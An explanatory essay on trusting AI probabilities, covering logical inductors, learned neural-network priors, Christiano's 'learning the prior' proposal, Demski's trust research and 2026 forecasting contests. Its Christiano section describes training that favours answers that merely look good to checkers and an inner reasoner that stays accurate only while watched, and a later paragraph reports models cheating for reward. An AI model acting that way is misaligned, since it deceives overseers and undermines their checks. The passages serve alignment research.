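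The algorithm works like a market. For every mathematical claim, there is a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Each day the algorithm sets a price for each share, and it will buy or sell at that price. A price of 50 cents means it gives the claim a probability of 50%. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell based on the prices. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process proves more and more theorems.

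*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) roughly defines a logical inductor as a market from which no efficient trader with a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits. A trader is efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

Suppose that each day the market prices a new claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7, long before anyone can calculate the digit. If the price were always 50 cents, a trader could sell one share a day, pay out $1 on about one claim in ten, and gain an average of 40 cents a share, so its profits would grow without limit. If the price were always 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents, but the criterion doesn't limit how long this takes, and a logical inductor's early prices can be very bad.

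### Trusting your own later calculations

Among the results that follow from this criterion is a theorem about self-trust. Let φ be a claim that the inductor considers on day n, and count it as 1 if true and 0 if false. Let p be a threshold, and let R show whether the inductor's price for φ on some chosen later day is above p. R is 0 if the later price is at or below p, 1 if it is above p by at least a small margin, and in between for prices within the margin. The theorem is

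Eₙ(φ × R) ≳ p × Eₙ(R)

where Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. Both φ and p may change from day to day, as long as an efficient program can list them. Unless Eₙ(R) is close to zero, you can divide both sides by it. The result says roughly that if the inductor supposes its later probability for φ will be above p, its probability for φ now is at least p.

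Total Trust has a similar form. The part of it that concerns single claims, which Dorst and colleagues call Simple Trust, is π(A | P(A) ≥ t) ≥ t. Multiplying both sides by the probability of the condition gives

π(A and P(A) ≥ t) ≥ t × π(P(A) ≥ t)

which matches the theorem term by term, but there are important differences between the theorem and Total Trust.

| | Total Trust | The self-trust theorem |
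|---|---|---|
| Principal | A coherent probability function | The inductor's prices on day n, which may be incoherent |
| Expert | Any unknown probability function | The same inductor's prices on a later day |
| Subject | Every quantity | Mathematical claims that an efficient program can list |
| Threshold | Exact | Blurred by a small margin |
| Accuracy | Holds exactly | Holds in the long run |
| Who satisfies it | Some principals, for some experts | Every logical inductor |

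The theorem covers only claims, so it doesn't show that the inductor would let its later self make every decision. Simple Trust doesn't guarantee that, even when it holds exactly.

The threshold is blurred because of self-reference. An example is the claim "the inductor's price for this claim next month will be at most 50 cents". If the price is above 50 cents, the claim is false, so nobody should be confident of it on that supposition. An exact threshold would therefore make trust impossible. With the blurred threshold, the theorem still holds, because the later price for such claims gets closer and closer to 50 cents, and R is near zero when the price is only slightly above the threshold.

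An inductor must come to trust itself, because otherwise traders could exploit it. Suppose that, for each of a long series of claims, it prices a share at 70 cents on the condition that next month's price will be above 80 cents. A trader can buy at 70 cents, with the purchase cancelled if the condition fails, and sell the share back next month for over 80. If the condition keeps being met, the trader's profits grow without limit. If it is almost never met but the inductor keeps treating it as likely, another trader can profit by betting against it. When the commuter didn't trust her later opinion about the train, the bookie made money from her in much the same way, but that was a single bet, and an inductor only has to prevent profits from accumulating forever.

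The theorem covers only the later prices that the algorithm produces when it runs correctly, so it doesn't conflict with the examples of people who foresee forgetting or taking a drug. If cosmic rays might alter the machine, the inductor needn't trust the numbers the machine will display.

Self-trust of this kind also answers the argument that nobody can prefer another function to their own. The algorithm and the theorems that the proving process will release already determine the later prices, so these prices form a particular function, as the argument supposes. But until the inductor calculates them, it can expect them to be better than its current prices.

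### A different inductor

The theorem doesn't extend to another inductor. Many algorithms meet the criterion, and their early prices can differ greatly, much as people can start from different priors. In the long run they agree about every claim that the proving process settles. But some claims can be neither proved nor refuted from the chosen axioms, and two inductors may give such a claim different probabilities forever.

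The trading strategy fails too. Suppose one inductor would give a claim 70% on the condition that another inductor's price for it next month is above 80 cents. A trader could buy from the first and sell to the second, just as a bookie can profit from a husband and wife who disagree. The criterion allows this, because it rules out only unlimited profits within a single inductor's market.

An inductor can still learn to trust another probability function from its record. If traders can see the other function's prices, and those prices are repeatedly more accurate when proofs arrive, a trader who follows them will profit until the inductor's own prices incorporate the same information. This takes time and works only for claims that someone eventually settles. The inductor needs such a record whether the other function belongs to a person, an AI or another copy of the algorithm with different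 starting prices.

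## A human's prior and the prior an AI learns

An AI system and its user can have the same goals and evidence but act differently because they started from different probabilities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem for AI assistants designed to do what their users prefer, citing work by Garber and colleagues. If you give rain a probability of 20% and your assistant gives it 60%, you might leave the umbrella at home when the assistant would pack it. Knowing where the assistant's prior came from helps you decide whose probability to use.

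### How training favours some answers

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function fits a set of examples. Many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well but give different answers in new cases. The network's design and the training method determine which of these settings the network ends up with. Researchers call this tendency to favor some settings over others inductive bias, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) treats it as the network's prior.

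A model with only two weights shows how this works. Suppose it sorts photographs of dogs into huskies and other breeds using two measurements. One is +1 if the dog looks like a wolf and −1 if it doesn't. The other is +3 if the lower half of the photograph is white and −3 if it isn't. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results, aiming for +1 for a husky and −1 for any other breed. In the training photographs, every husky looks like a wolf and stands on snow, and no other dog does either. The weights fit all the photographs perfectly if

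w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

The weights 1 and 0 satisfy this by using only the dog, and the weights 0 and 1/3 satisfy it by using only the snow. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent, the standard training method, ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. For a husky on grass, the measurements are +1 and −3, so the model gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and classifies the dog as another breed.

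Choosing the smallest weights amounts to starting with a prior under which each weight is probably close to zero, then picking the most probable weights given the photographs. The model relies on snow because the snow measurement has larger values, so a small weight on it has a large effect on the model's output. The designers never decided that snow was a good guide to a dog's breed.

In a large network, training may favour the function with the smallest weights, the one that is easiest to reach, or the one that still works when parts of the network are switched off at random. Nobody can write down the resulting prior as a list of probabilities. It is a prior only in a loose sense, because ordinary training produces one fitted function rather than updated probabilities over all the functions that fit. After training, the network's outputs serve as its prior for anything a user tells it.

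### Why Christiano calls this a safety problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that neural networks start from the wrong prior, one that does not capture what humans believe. As a result, they need more data than they should and generalise in ways that people would not endorse. He concluded that this is a safety problem as well as an inefficiency, despite the objection that a poor prior might hold back safe and unsafe AI systems equally because both will use neural networks.

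His argument starts with universal priors, which spread their probability over every pattern that a computer program could generate. A prior P is universal if, for any other computable prior Q, there is a constant c above zero such that

P(x) > c × Q(x)

for every possible series of observations x. Taking logarithms shows that P's total logarithmic loss can exceed Q's by at most log(1/c). If c is one in a million, the excess over the whole series is at most what you would lose by giving 50% to each of twenty events that Q had correctly predicted with certainty. A universal prior therefore can't do much worse than a better one in the long run, however strange it is.

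Under this guarantee, the whole excess loss may still fall on the first questions that matter. The guarantee also assumes that the predictor learns each answer before predicting the next, so if nobody can ever check the answers to some questions, no later data will correct the prior's mistakes about them.

Christiano thinks the mismatch does the most harm on such questions. Suppose people train a model to answer questions by rewarding the answers they judge correct. A model that gives true answers will do well, but so will a model that gives whatever answers look best to the people checking. The two policies give the same answers wherever people can check reliably, but may differ elsewhere. Christiano argues that the policy of looking good may be simpler, because it deals only with what people can verify, and that training may therefore favour it. This policy plays the same role as snow in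 the husky example.

He expects this to disadvantage AI systems meant to make people's lives go well in the long run, which will need to answer many questions that nobody can check. A system that pursues a simple goal, such as increasing a bank balance, can see how well it is doing and may never need to answer such a question.

Christiano also worries about how a predictor with a poor prior might come to make good predictions. He imagines a programming language where you have to type every character ten times. The shortest program that predicts well in this language might begin by defining a more convenient language, then use that for everything else. In the same way, a successful predictor might contain a reasoner with a better prior. That reasoner might have an unrelated goal and make accurate predictions only because they currently serve that goal. When people could no longer check its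 predictions, it would have no reason to keep them accurate.

Christiano said it was unclear how serious these problems would be in practice, but he thought there was a reasonable chance they would matter. *Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that the argument relies on an informal idea of simplicity. In the two-weight model you can calculate which rule has the smallest weights, but nobody knows how to calculate whether answering truthfully is simpler for a large network than giving answers that look good.

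### Writing the assumptions down

Christiano proposed a remedy he called learning the prior, which is to make the system's assumptions explicit so that people can judge them. Let D be a set of questions with known answers, such as forecasting questions from the past few years. Let D* be the questions you care about, such as forecasting questions about the coming years. If D were small, a person could study it and use what they learned to answer D*, but nobody can do this when D contains billions of examples.

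The proposal therefore looks for a piece of writing, z, that contains what a person would have learned from D. For forecasting, z might include some models of how trends continue, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. The procedure has five steps:

1. People judge how plausible different versions of z are before seeing the data. It is hard to give a long document an absolute probability, so they can compare two versions and say which is more likely. A model learns to predict these judgements.
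2. People look at single questions from D, take z as given, and say how probable each answer is. Another model learns to predict these probabilities.
3. A computer searches for the z that makes log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z) as large as possible. The sum covers every question x in D with its known answer y. As the search reaches new versions of z, people judge some of those too, and the developers retrain both models.
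4. People use the best z to answer a random sample of the questions in D*.
5. A final model learns to predict these answers, then answers the rest of D* as a person using z would.

No one has to consider more than one example from D at a time. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) restated the proposal under that name and illustrated it with the huskies. In her version, z is a set of instructions for identifying breeds, and the labellers don't know what a husky looks like. The table adds numbers to her example. D contains 20 photographs, half of them of huskies, and the scores use natural logarithms.

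| Instructions (z) | How plausible people find z | Probability of the correct label for each photograph in D | Score | Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves | 0.1 | 0.95 | −3.3 | 95% |
| A photograph shows a husky if its lower half is white | 0.0001 | 0.95 | −10.2 | 5% |
| No guidance | 0.5 | 0.5 | −14.6 | 50% |

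The photographs are strong evidence against having no guidance, but they fit the other two instructions equally well. People's sense of how words for animals work favors one of those two over the other by a factor of a thousand.

The score is Bayes' theorem in logarithmic form, apart from a constant. Barnes explains that the result would match that of a reasoner who started with the human prior and conditioned on all of D. This requires z to represent the full set of updated probabilities. If z is only the most probable hypothesis, the result can differ. Suppose one hypothesis with a probability of 40% implies that a dog is a husky, while two others with 30% each imply that it isn't. Following the most probable hypothesis gives "husky", though the dog is probably something else. Christiano wanted z to represent the full set, but *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds that the concrete descriptions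 of the method seem to produce only the best hypothesis.

A reader asked Christiano whether the last step brings back the original problem, since the final model is also a neural network with a strange prior. Christiano replied that the strange prior does little harm there, because people can label as many random examples from D* as the model needs. In the two-weight model, for example, if people correctly label a husky on grass, the weights must satisfy both w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ = 1. The only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so snow no longer affects the model's output.

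Random examples protect only against common mistakes. Suppose people label 1,000 answers, and the model then gives 10,000 more. If it randomly gives a disastrous answer one time in 10,000, it has about a 90% chance of giving none during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method ensures good answers only on average and that developers would need something else to prevent rare failures.

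### Asking people to judge a library

A few pages of advice could not contain everything a large network learns from billions of examples. Christiano suggested that z might have to be as large as a library for the system to outperform people. People would then need AI systems to help them use z, perhaps by debating what it implies about a question or by splitting it into parts small enough to read.

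According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, using such a z is easier than judging how plausible it is. To identify a dog, a person needs only the passages about similar dogs. To judge the plausibility of z, they need the probability that everything in it is true. If z consisted of 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely, the probability that all of them were true would be about 1 in 23,000. A single statement that was certainly false would reduce that probability to zero.

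Real statements aren't independent, and nobody can think about all the connections among thousands of them. Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger discussed this problem in 2022. Irving hoped that people could judge a few statements at a time and that some formula would combine these judgements into a probability for the whole set. The formula might assume that each statement depends directly on only a few others. But a network can generate a long chain of statements, starting with one about huskies and ending with "Ripe tomatoes are usually red", in which each differs only slightly from the last. Every statement is then closely connected with many others, and there is no natural place to divide the chain.

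A four-sided die shows why judgements about small groups are not enough. Consider these claims about one roll:

- It is 1 or 2. It is 1 or 3. It is 1 or 4.
- It is 1 or 2. It is 1 or 3. It is 2 or 3.

In each line, every claim has a probability of 1/2 and every pair of claims has a probability of 1/4 of both being true. But all three claims in the upper line are true if the die lands on 1, which has a probability of 1/4, while the three in the lower line can't all be true. Someone who knew only the probabilities of single claims and pairs couldn't tell the two cases apart. An AI system arguing for a false z could exploit this by citing true facts about every pair. Irving and Shah thought researchers would need to understand when such arguments fail, so that they could rule them out or leave a margin for error.

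Christiano acknowledged that finding a good z might be much harder than fitting a network to D directly, and developers might not use a safer method that produced worse models. A commenter on Barnes's post objected that people are bad at assigning priors even to simple statements, which is the main reason they need science. Someone replied that people would only have to judge, with AI help, whether a change made z more or less plausible. That makes each judgement easier, but a long series of them could still produce a z that nobody would have endorsed as a whole.

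Even a perfect z might not remove the danger that worried Christiano most. Shah pointed out that the procedure gives an AI system an incentive to generalise as people do, but doesn't guarantee that it will. A power-seeking system could still imitate human answers as long as that was useful.

### From a written prior to reading the network

About a year after making the proposal, Christiano said he had moved away from the idea of a huge text that another model would produce on demand. He now thought z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary trained network. Irving thought z would probably be a network's weights.

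Barnes had already described a version of this in which z is a neural network together with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People judge whether the network's structure makes sense given the notes. If they saw that a snow detector could trigger the husky detector even when no ears or fur were detected, they would give that z a low prior. In this version, people don't have to describe in words everything needed to recognise an ear. It is also close to Chris Olah's idea of microscope AI, in which researchers train a network, study what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves without running the network. Both ideas depend on finding a form in which people can understand everything the network has learned, and nobody knows whether such a form exists.

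The proposal remained a research direction. Barnes said on a podcast in 2021 that she didn't think anyone had a version that would work in practice, though impractical versions seemed to do the right sort of thing. In late 2021 Christiano and two colleagues turned to the more direct question of how to train a model to report what it knows. *Notes on Learning the Prior* ends its discussion of the technical problems by asking whether it is time to give up, and leaves the question open.

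A commenter saw big similarities between imitative generalisation and the method in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), which improves a language model's written instructions without changing its weights. Another language model reads examples of the first one's work, with the reward for each, and proposes better instructions. The process repeats and keeps the instructions that earn the most reward. The researchers tested the method on tasks where the model could earn reward by cheating, and the improved instructions described the cheating in plain language. Deleting those passages made the model behave better and preserved its legitimate gains.

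Like z, the instructions record what the system has learned in a form people can read. But the search selects them only for reward, whereas Christiano's search also counts how plausible people find z. People apply their judgement when they read the finished instructions and decide what to delete. Nobody has to calculate a prior for a long document this way, but people may still overlook a false assumption that doesn't look like cheating.

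### When the human prior is worse

Learning the prior treats human judgements of plausibility as the standard, and those judgements may be wrong. In the instructions about huskies, the snow rule might give each correct label in D a probability of 0.99, while the rule about wolf-like dogs gives each 0.95. Each photograph would then slightly favour the snow rule. After 168 photographs, the snow rule would overcome its thousandfold disadvantage in plausibility, and the search would select it even though it fails on grass.

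Suppose instead that the AI has found a strange pattern that really does hold on D*, and that people also consider it a thousand times less plausible than the usual explanation. If it fits D just as well as the snow rule did, it will also need 168 examples to outscore the usual explanation. If people consider it a million times less plausible, it will need 335. A misleading pattern and a surprising discovery get the same score if they look equally implausible and fit the data equally well. A stronger human prior therefore protects better against misleading patterns, but it also means that surprising discoveries take more examples to accept.

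Some knowledge may never reach this test. Barnes notes that conveying everything a vision model has learned about images would take an extremely long text, and she thinks it is much less clear how to help a person understand instructions about protein folding. If z can contain only what people can understand, the final model may lack much of what an ordinary network would have learned from the same data.

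The origins of the two priors don't clearly favour the human one either. Evolution and culture shaped human expectations mostly on matters that affected people's lives, and human intuition is a poor guide to many scientific questions. Developers choose network designs and training methods partly by testing how well the resulting models predict unseen data. A network's prior therefore comes from a process that responds to the truth, which Hanson's argument requires of any prior worth keeping. But these tests cover only questions with known answers, so they give developers no direct way to favour a prior that does well on questions nobody can check.

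Christiano can answer that he means the prior people would endorse after reflection, not their first guesses. He wants the system's own prior to be as good as possible by that standard. If people have reason to think a network's expectations about proteins are better than theirs, their reflective prior already takes this into account. This answer makes the goal more attractive but harder to test. The procedure collects the judgements people actually make, and it works only if those are close enough to the ones they would endorse after much more thought.

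### Which advantages have a theorem behind them

An AI might deserve trust because it has more evidence than you, processes evidence better, or started from a better prior. You often can't tell which of these explains its answer. Suppose three heads in a row raise your probability that the coin is weighted from 1% to 6%, but an AI reports about 86%. It might have seen the same three heads and started at 50%, or it might have started at 1%, like you, and seen eleven heads in a row. You should adopt its figure if it saw eleven heads, but if it started at 50%, it has no evidence that you lack.

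| The AI's advantage | Mathematical support for deferring | What the result requires |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence | Good's theorem, and Blackwell's more general one | The AI has your prior, has all your evidence and conditions on it correctly |
| Better processing | The self-trust theorem for logical inductors | The AI is a later stage of your own reasoning, and you consider the long run |
| A better prior | None | A track record, or a reason to think that the prior's origin tracks the truth |

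If you have evidence that the AI lacks, you can combine it with the AI's report using likelihood ratios, but you still have to separate the AI's evidence from its prior.

Better processing is also a well-supported reason to trust an AI if the AI merely carries out a calculation you specified. If a program correctly works out what your own prior implies, you should accept its answer for the same reason you accept a calculator's. The self-trust theorem covers a reasoner's own later calculations, but neither case describes a network that learned to reason in its own way.

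The claim that another prior is better than yours rests on evidence about that particular prior, because the equivalence between Total Trust and expected accuracy doesn't establish whether it is reasonable to expect the AI to be more accurate than you. That evidence is weakest on questions that nobody can check.

### One inductor for people and another for AI

Abram Demski's current research aims to fill some of this gap. *Abram Demski*, his page on the website of the research training programme MATS, describes a model with two logical inductors, the market-like algorithms that assign improving probabilities to unproved claims. One represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the other the progress of AI. He asks when one should trust the other. He wants to identify the assumptions a safety argument needs and connect them rigorously to its conclusion. He doesn't expect to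 prove that any system is absolutely safe, since that would be impossible without assumptions.

Demski began with the simpler case of an agent that trusts itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maintain their properties over time, even if they can change themselves. Earlier researchers had considered agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets some criterion. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent mathematical system can't prove that everything it proves is true, so such an agent couldn't approve a successor just because the successor would use the same system of proof. Agents that rely on probabilities avoid this obstacle, and the paper sketches conditions under which they would keep their own way of making decisions.

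Since the self-trust theorem doesn't extend to a second inductor, trust between the two needs an additional condition. One could be formed by replacing the inductor's own later probability in the theorem with the AI's probability. Conditional on the AI's probability for a claim being above some threshold, the human inductor's probability for the claim must then be at least roughly that threshold in the long run. Only some pairs of inductors would meet this condition. A Total Trust version of the condition would have to cover quantities as well as claims.

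Track records can help establish this kind of trust, but only partly. Suppose two traders in the human inductor's market both copy the AI's prices on claims that someone will eventually settle. On claims that nobody will ever settle, one still copies the AI and the other ignores it. Both make the same profits on the settled claims, so we can't tell from those profits which trader is right about the rest. Christiano saw the same difficulty in training networks on questions people can check.

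In June 2026, Demski published *What comes with cheap math?*, a post about his work with Anson Berns on trust between logical inductors. They had spent about two months extending the results of Dorst and colleagues to this setting, which gave them an abstract criterion for when an AI is trustworthy. They then looked at whether particular proposals for building a trustworthy AI would meet it. Berns concentrated on negative results and Demski on positive ones. Demski suggests that the model might also show when self-improving AI systems will turn out well, and how people should give an AI feedback on moral questions they are unsure about.

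These results are provisional. AI systems, mainly Claude Opus 4.8, produced most of the material, and Demski had not finished checking it. He had asked Claude to verify the results in Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows, but he had not read the Lean proofs or even the exact statements of the theorems. He had relied on conversations with the AI to check whether those statements matched its explanations in ordinary language. This process had already exposed several large gaps between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified, and he expected more.

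The results may not be useful even if Lean verifies every proof. An AI can make a theorem easier to prove by adding unrealistic assumptions, and Lean will still accept the proof. Demski was therefore working through the arguments himself and rewriting them in his own words. He released the chats, summaries and recordings so that others could continue the work, and warned that they probably contained some worthless AI-generated text.

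He also lists ways the model is too simple. It leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a forecast that a bank will fail that causes its customers to withdraw their money. It uses a decision theory that he regards as naive. It concerns only what an AI's training should aim for and doesn't address the possibility that training will produce a system with some other aim. Demski expected a rough draft of his own account to take at least a couple more weeks, but by early October 2026 *What comes with cheap math?* still had no link to one.

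## What forecasting records show about AI probabilities

The most direct evidence that an AI's probabilities deserve trust is its track record, and AI systems now compete against people in forecasting contests. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Most people are much less accurate. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* ranked the public's median forecast 22nd on its leaderboard, down from second a year earlier. So on a short-term public question where you have no special information, it usually makes sense to prefer a leading system's probability to your own.

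### Three contests in 2026

| Contest | Questions | Human comparison | Result for the AI systems | Human forecasts they could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Yes-or-no questions, half from prediction platforms and half from data series | Superforecasters, who answered in July 2024 | Several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters | Market prices, on half of the questions |
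| Metaculus bot tournament, January to April 2026 | 99 questions that people also answered | Ten forecasters with excellent records | −1.25 points per question (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37) | None from the ten forecasters |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Questions that resolved by September | Hundreds of entrants | First, second and fifth places | Probably the community's forecasts |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy,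 but they do not show that the systems are equally accurate.

The superforecasters and the AI systems also answered different questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and the systems answered later questions, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them. It warns that this becomes less reliable over time. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasts, objects that the systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

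The forecasting platform Metaculus made a cleaner comparison, because its people and bots answered the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares the median forecast of ten bots with that of ten people it calls Pros. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where each probability is the one that the team gave to what actually happened. An average of −1.25 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 99% as much probability as the Pros did. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20.03, which corresponds to 82%. The bots therefore nearly closed the gap in a year, although nine of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

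On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Its developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and a high place in one season depends partly on luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such successes to exhibition results.

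### How much was copying?

An AI system can score well by repeating what human forecasters already think. ForecastBench makes this easy on its market questions, because its prompts include a price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The superforecasters had a price too. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price in the prompt unchanged. Scores run from 0 to 100, with 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always answering 50%.

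| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

On the leaderboard, 204 of the 273 systems scored no better than a copier. Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against a harder target, the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, none demonstrably beat that price and 442 did demonstrably worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. When tested separately from the rest, both beat the price, with Brier scores lower by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus considers the separate test fair because others had already singled out these two.

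A system that copies the market price can improve your forecast if you haven't seen the price, but its figure isn't further evidence if you have. Copying also gives you no reason to trust the system on questions that have no market. The other half of ForecastBench is more informative about those. Its dataset questions come from templates applied to series such as economic statistics and share prices, so there is no crowd forecast to copy. The institute reports that AI systems matched the superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, and that by July 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. It adds that these questions suit language models because they involve looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar things have happened.

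Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts in its bot tournament, so the bots could not have copied them. But the bots could search the web, and some questions also appeared on the main Metaculus site, so they may have found other human forecasts. Copying is harder to rule out in the Cup, because Metaculus advised entrants in an earlier season to check the community's forecasts. A bot that follows this advice and wins has still done better than the crowd, but we can't tell from its score how it would have done without the crowd's forecasts.

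### Calibration and training

A system can have a good overall score and still be poorly calibrated, so that the things it rates 90% likely don't happen 90% of the time. One way to detect this is to recalibrate its past forecasts and see whether they improve. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits a straight line to the log odds:

new log odds = a + b × reported log odds

If a is 0 and b is 0.7, for example, a report of 90% becomes 82% and a report of 10% becomes 18%.

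*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses and about 80 outside sources, reports that Platt scaling reduced the Brier scores of bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. When the slope b is positive, the method keeps a bot's forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve resolution and the whole improvement must come from calibration. A calibration loss of 0.016 corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the probability a bot reports and how often events given that probability happen. That is large enough to matter for many decisions, though these bots are now more than a year old.

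Some developers already make this correction themselves. The AIA Forecaster, a system that uses several AI agents, applies Platt scaling as its last step. A cruder method is to cap forecasts, for instance at 2% and 98%. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the prize-winning bots capped their forecasts, and among the winners capping was correlated with higher scores. Both methods change the number after the model has produced it, so the probability you see may depend on the developer's choices as well as on the model.

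Developers can also train the model itself on questions whose answers are now known. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes Foresight-32B, a model trained this way, which achieved a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions it had not seen. A much larger model without that training scored 0.211. These figures don't show whether calibration or resolution improved. Results also depend on the optimisation target. Metaculus optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 to make the model's forecasts agree with the community's. The prompt succeeded, but in live forecasting it earned 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original prompt.

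Tests on old questions can make a system look better than it is. A model may have read about the outcome during training, or its search tool may find an article written after the event. Asking the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score between models pretending not to know something and models that didn't know it. The three contests of 2026 avoid this problem because nobody knew the answers when the systems made their forecasts.

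Other experiments help explain where the accuracy comes from. When researchers removed web search from the AIA Forecaster in a live test, its Brier score became 3.6 times as bad. Much of such a system's advantage therefore comes from evidence that you could in principle look up yourself. How the system processes evidence also matters. When Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, the higher-effort version of each model scored better. If reasoning effort made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, but they were not fully independent because they all used the same questions.

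### People and AI together

You can combine your own forecast with an AI's. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. This result doesn't show that a person and the assistant together beat the assistant alone, because that requires scoring the assistant's own forecasts too. To find out whether people moved too far or too little, you would also need to know what each of them thought before consulting it.

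In 2,916 matched cases, ForecastBench's baseline models made forecasts with and without the market price as advice. Using the price raised their score from 51.5 to 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it. They did worse than the market because they departed from the price when they should have kept it. The models had no access to news, so they had little to add. A person with no special knowledge who adjusts a good system's forecast by instinct risks making the same mistake.

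The superforecasters also had a market price, and they scored much better than they would have by copying it. Their written reasons mention the price, and one forecaster considered a price of 36% about right. They evidently knew when to depart from it, but nobody scored them without it, so it isn't clear how much it helped them.

The Metaculus tournament suggests that combining good human and AI forecasts could work well. The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, their margins tended to be larger, so the two teams were often wrong on different questions. Because the scoring rule is logarithmic, the average of two probabilities never scores below the average of their scores. Averaging the two teams' forecasts would therefore have finished at most 0.63 points per question behind the Pros, and could have finished ahead of both teams.

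### Turning 42 out of 50 into a weight

Tournament averages measure a system's overall performance, but to use a particular probability from it, you need to know how often its past claims at that probability were true. Suppose an AI has assigned 90% to 50 claims that have since been resolved, and 42 were true. If it were perfectly calibrated, you would expect 45.

Let q be the true long-run frequency for such reports. If you start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after s successes in n questions your estimate of q and its standard deviation are

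m = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

√(m(1 − m) / (n + 3))

With 42 successes in 50, the estimate is 43/52, or about 0.83, and the standard deviation is about 0.05. When the AI next gives 90% on a similar question, and you know nothing else about it, your credence should be 83%. If a ticket that pays $1 costs 85 cents, the AI's probability implies you should buy it, but at 83% you should expect to lose about 2 cents.

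The record doesn't prove that the AI is overconfident, since a perfectly calibrated system would get 42 or fewer right about 12% of the time. Your estimate also depends on your prior. Under a uniform prior, claims the AI reports at 90% are as likely to have a true frequency of 10% as of 90%, which is too pessimistic about a system that did well elsewhere. If your prior were equivalent to having seen 18 out of 20 such claims come true, your estimate would be 60/70, or 86%.

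You can also express the record as a weight on the AI's log odds. The log odds of 90% are 2.20 and those of 43/52 are 1.56, so the weight is 1.56/2.20, or 0.71. It plays the same role as b in Platt scaling. This weight applies only to reports of 90%, because the AI might be well calibrated at 60% and badly overconfident at 99%.

If your own evidence alone makes you, say, 20% confident of a claim, you can combine that figure with the corrected one using the formula for independent evidence.

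| Situation | Your credence after the AI's 90% |
|---|---|
| The AI had already taken your evidence into account | 83% |
| Your evidence is independent, and half of such claims are true | 54% |
| Your evidence is independent, and a third of such claims are true | 70% |

Without the correction, the middle row would give 69%, so the AI's record lowers your credence by 15 points.

An overconfident AI may still be more accurate than you. Its average Brier loss on the 50 questions is 0.138, while yours would have been 0.154 if you had said 70% every time. In that case, you should have preferred the AI's probability to your own, even without correcting for its overconfidence. But you could have done better than the AI if you had been able to tell which eight claims were likely to fail.

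### When the next question is different

The 83% applies to a new question only if you have no reason to think it differs from the 50 in a way that matters, so it matters who chose the 50. Suppose 100 systems each give 90% on 50 questions, and the true frequency for all of them is 83%. There is an 88% chance that at least one will get 47 or more right, and its developer can advertise a frequency of at least 94%. Metaculus guarded against this by using one set of questions to choose its team of ten bots and another to compare them with the Pros.

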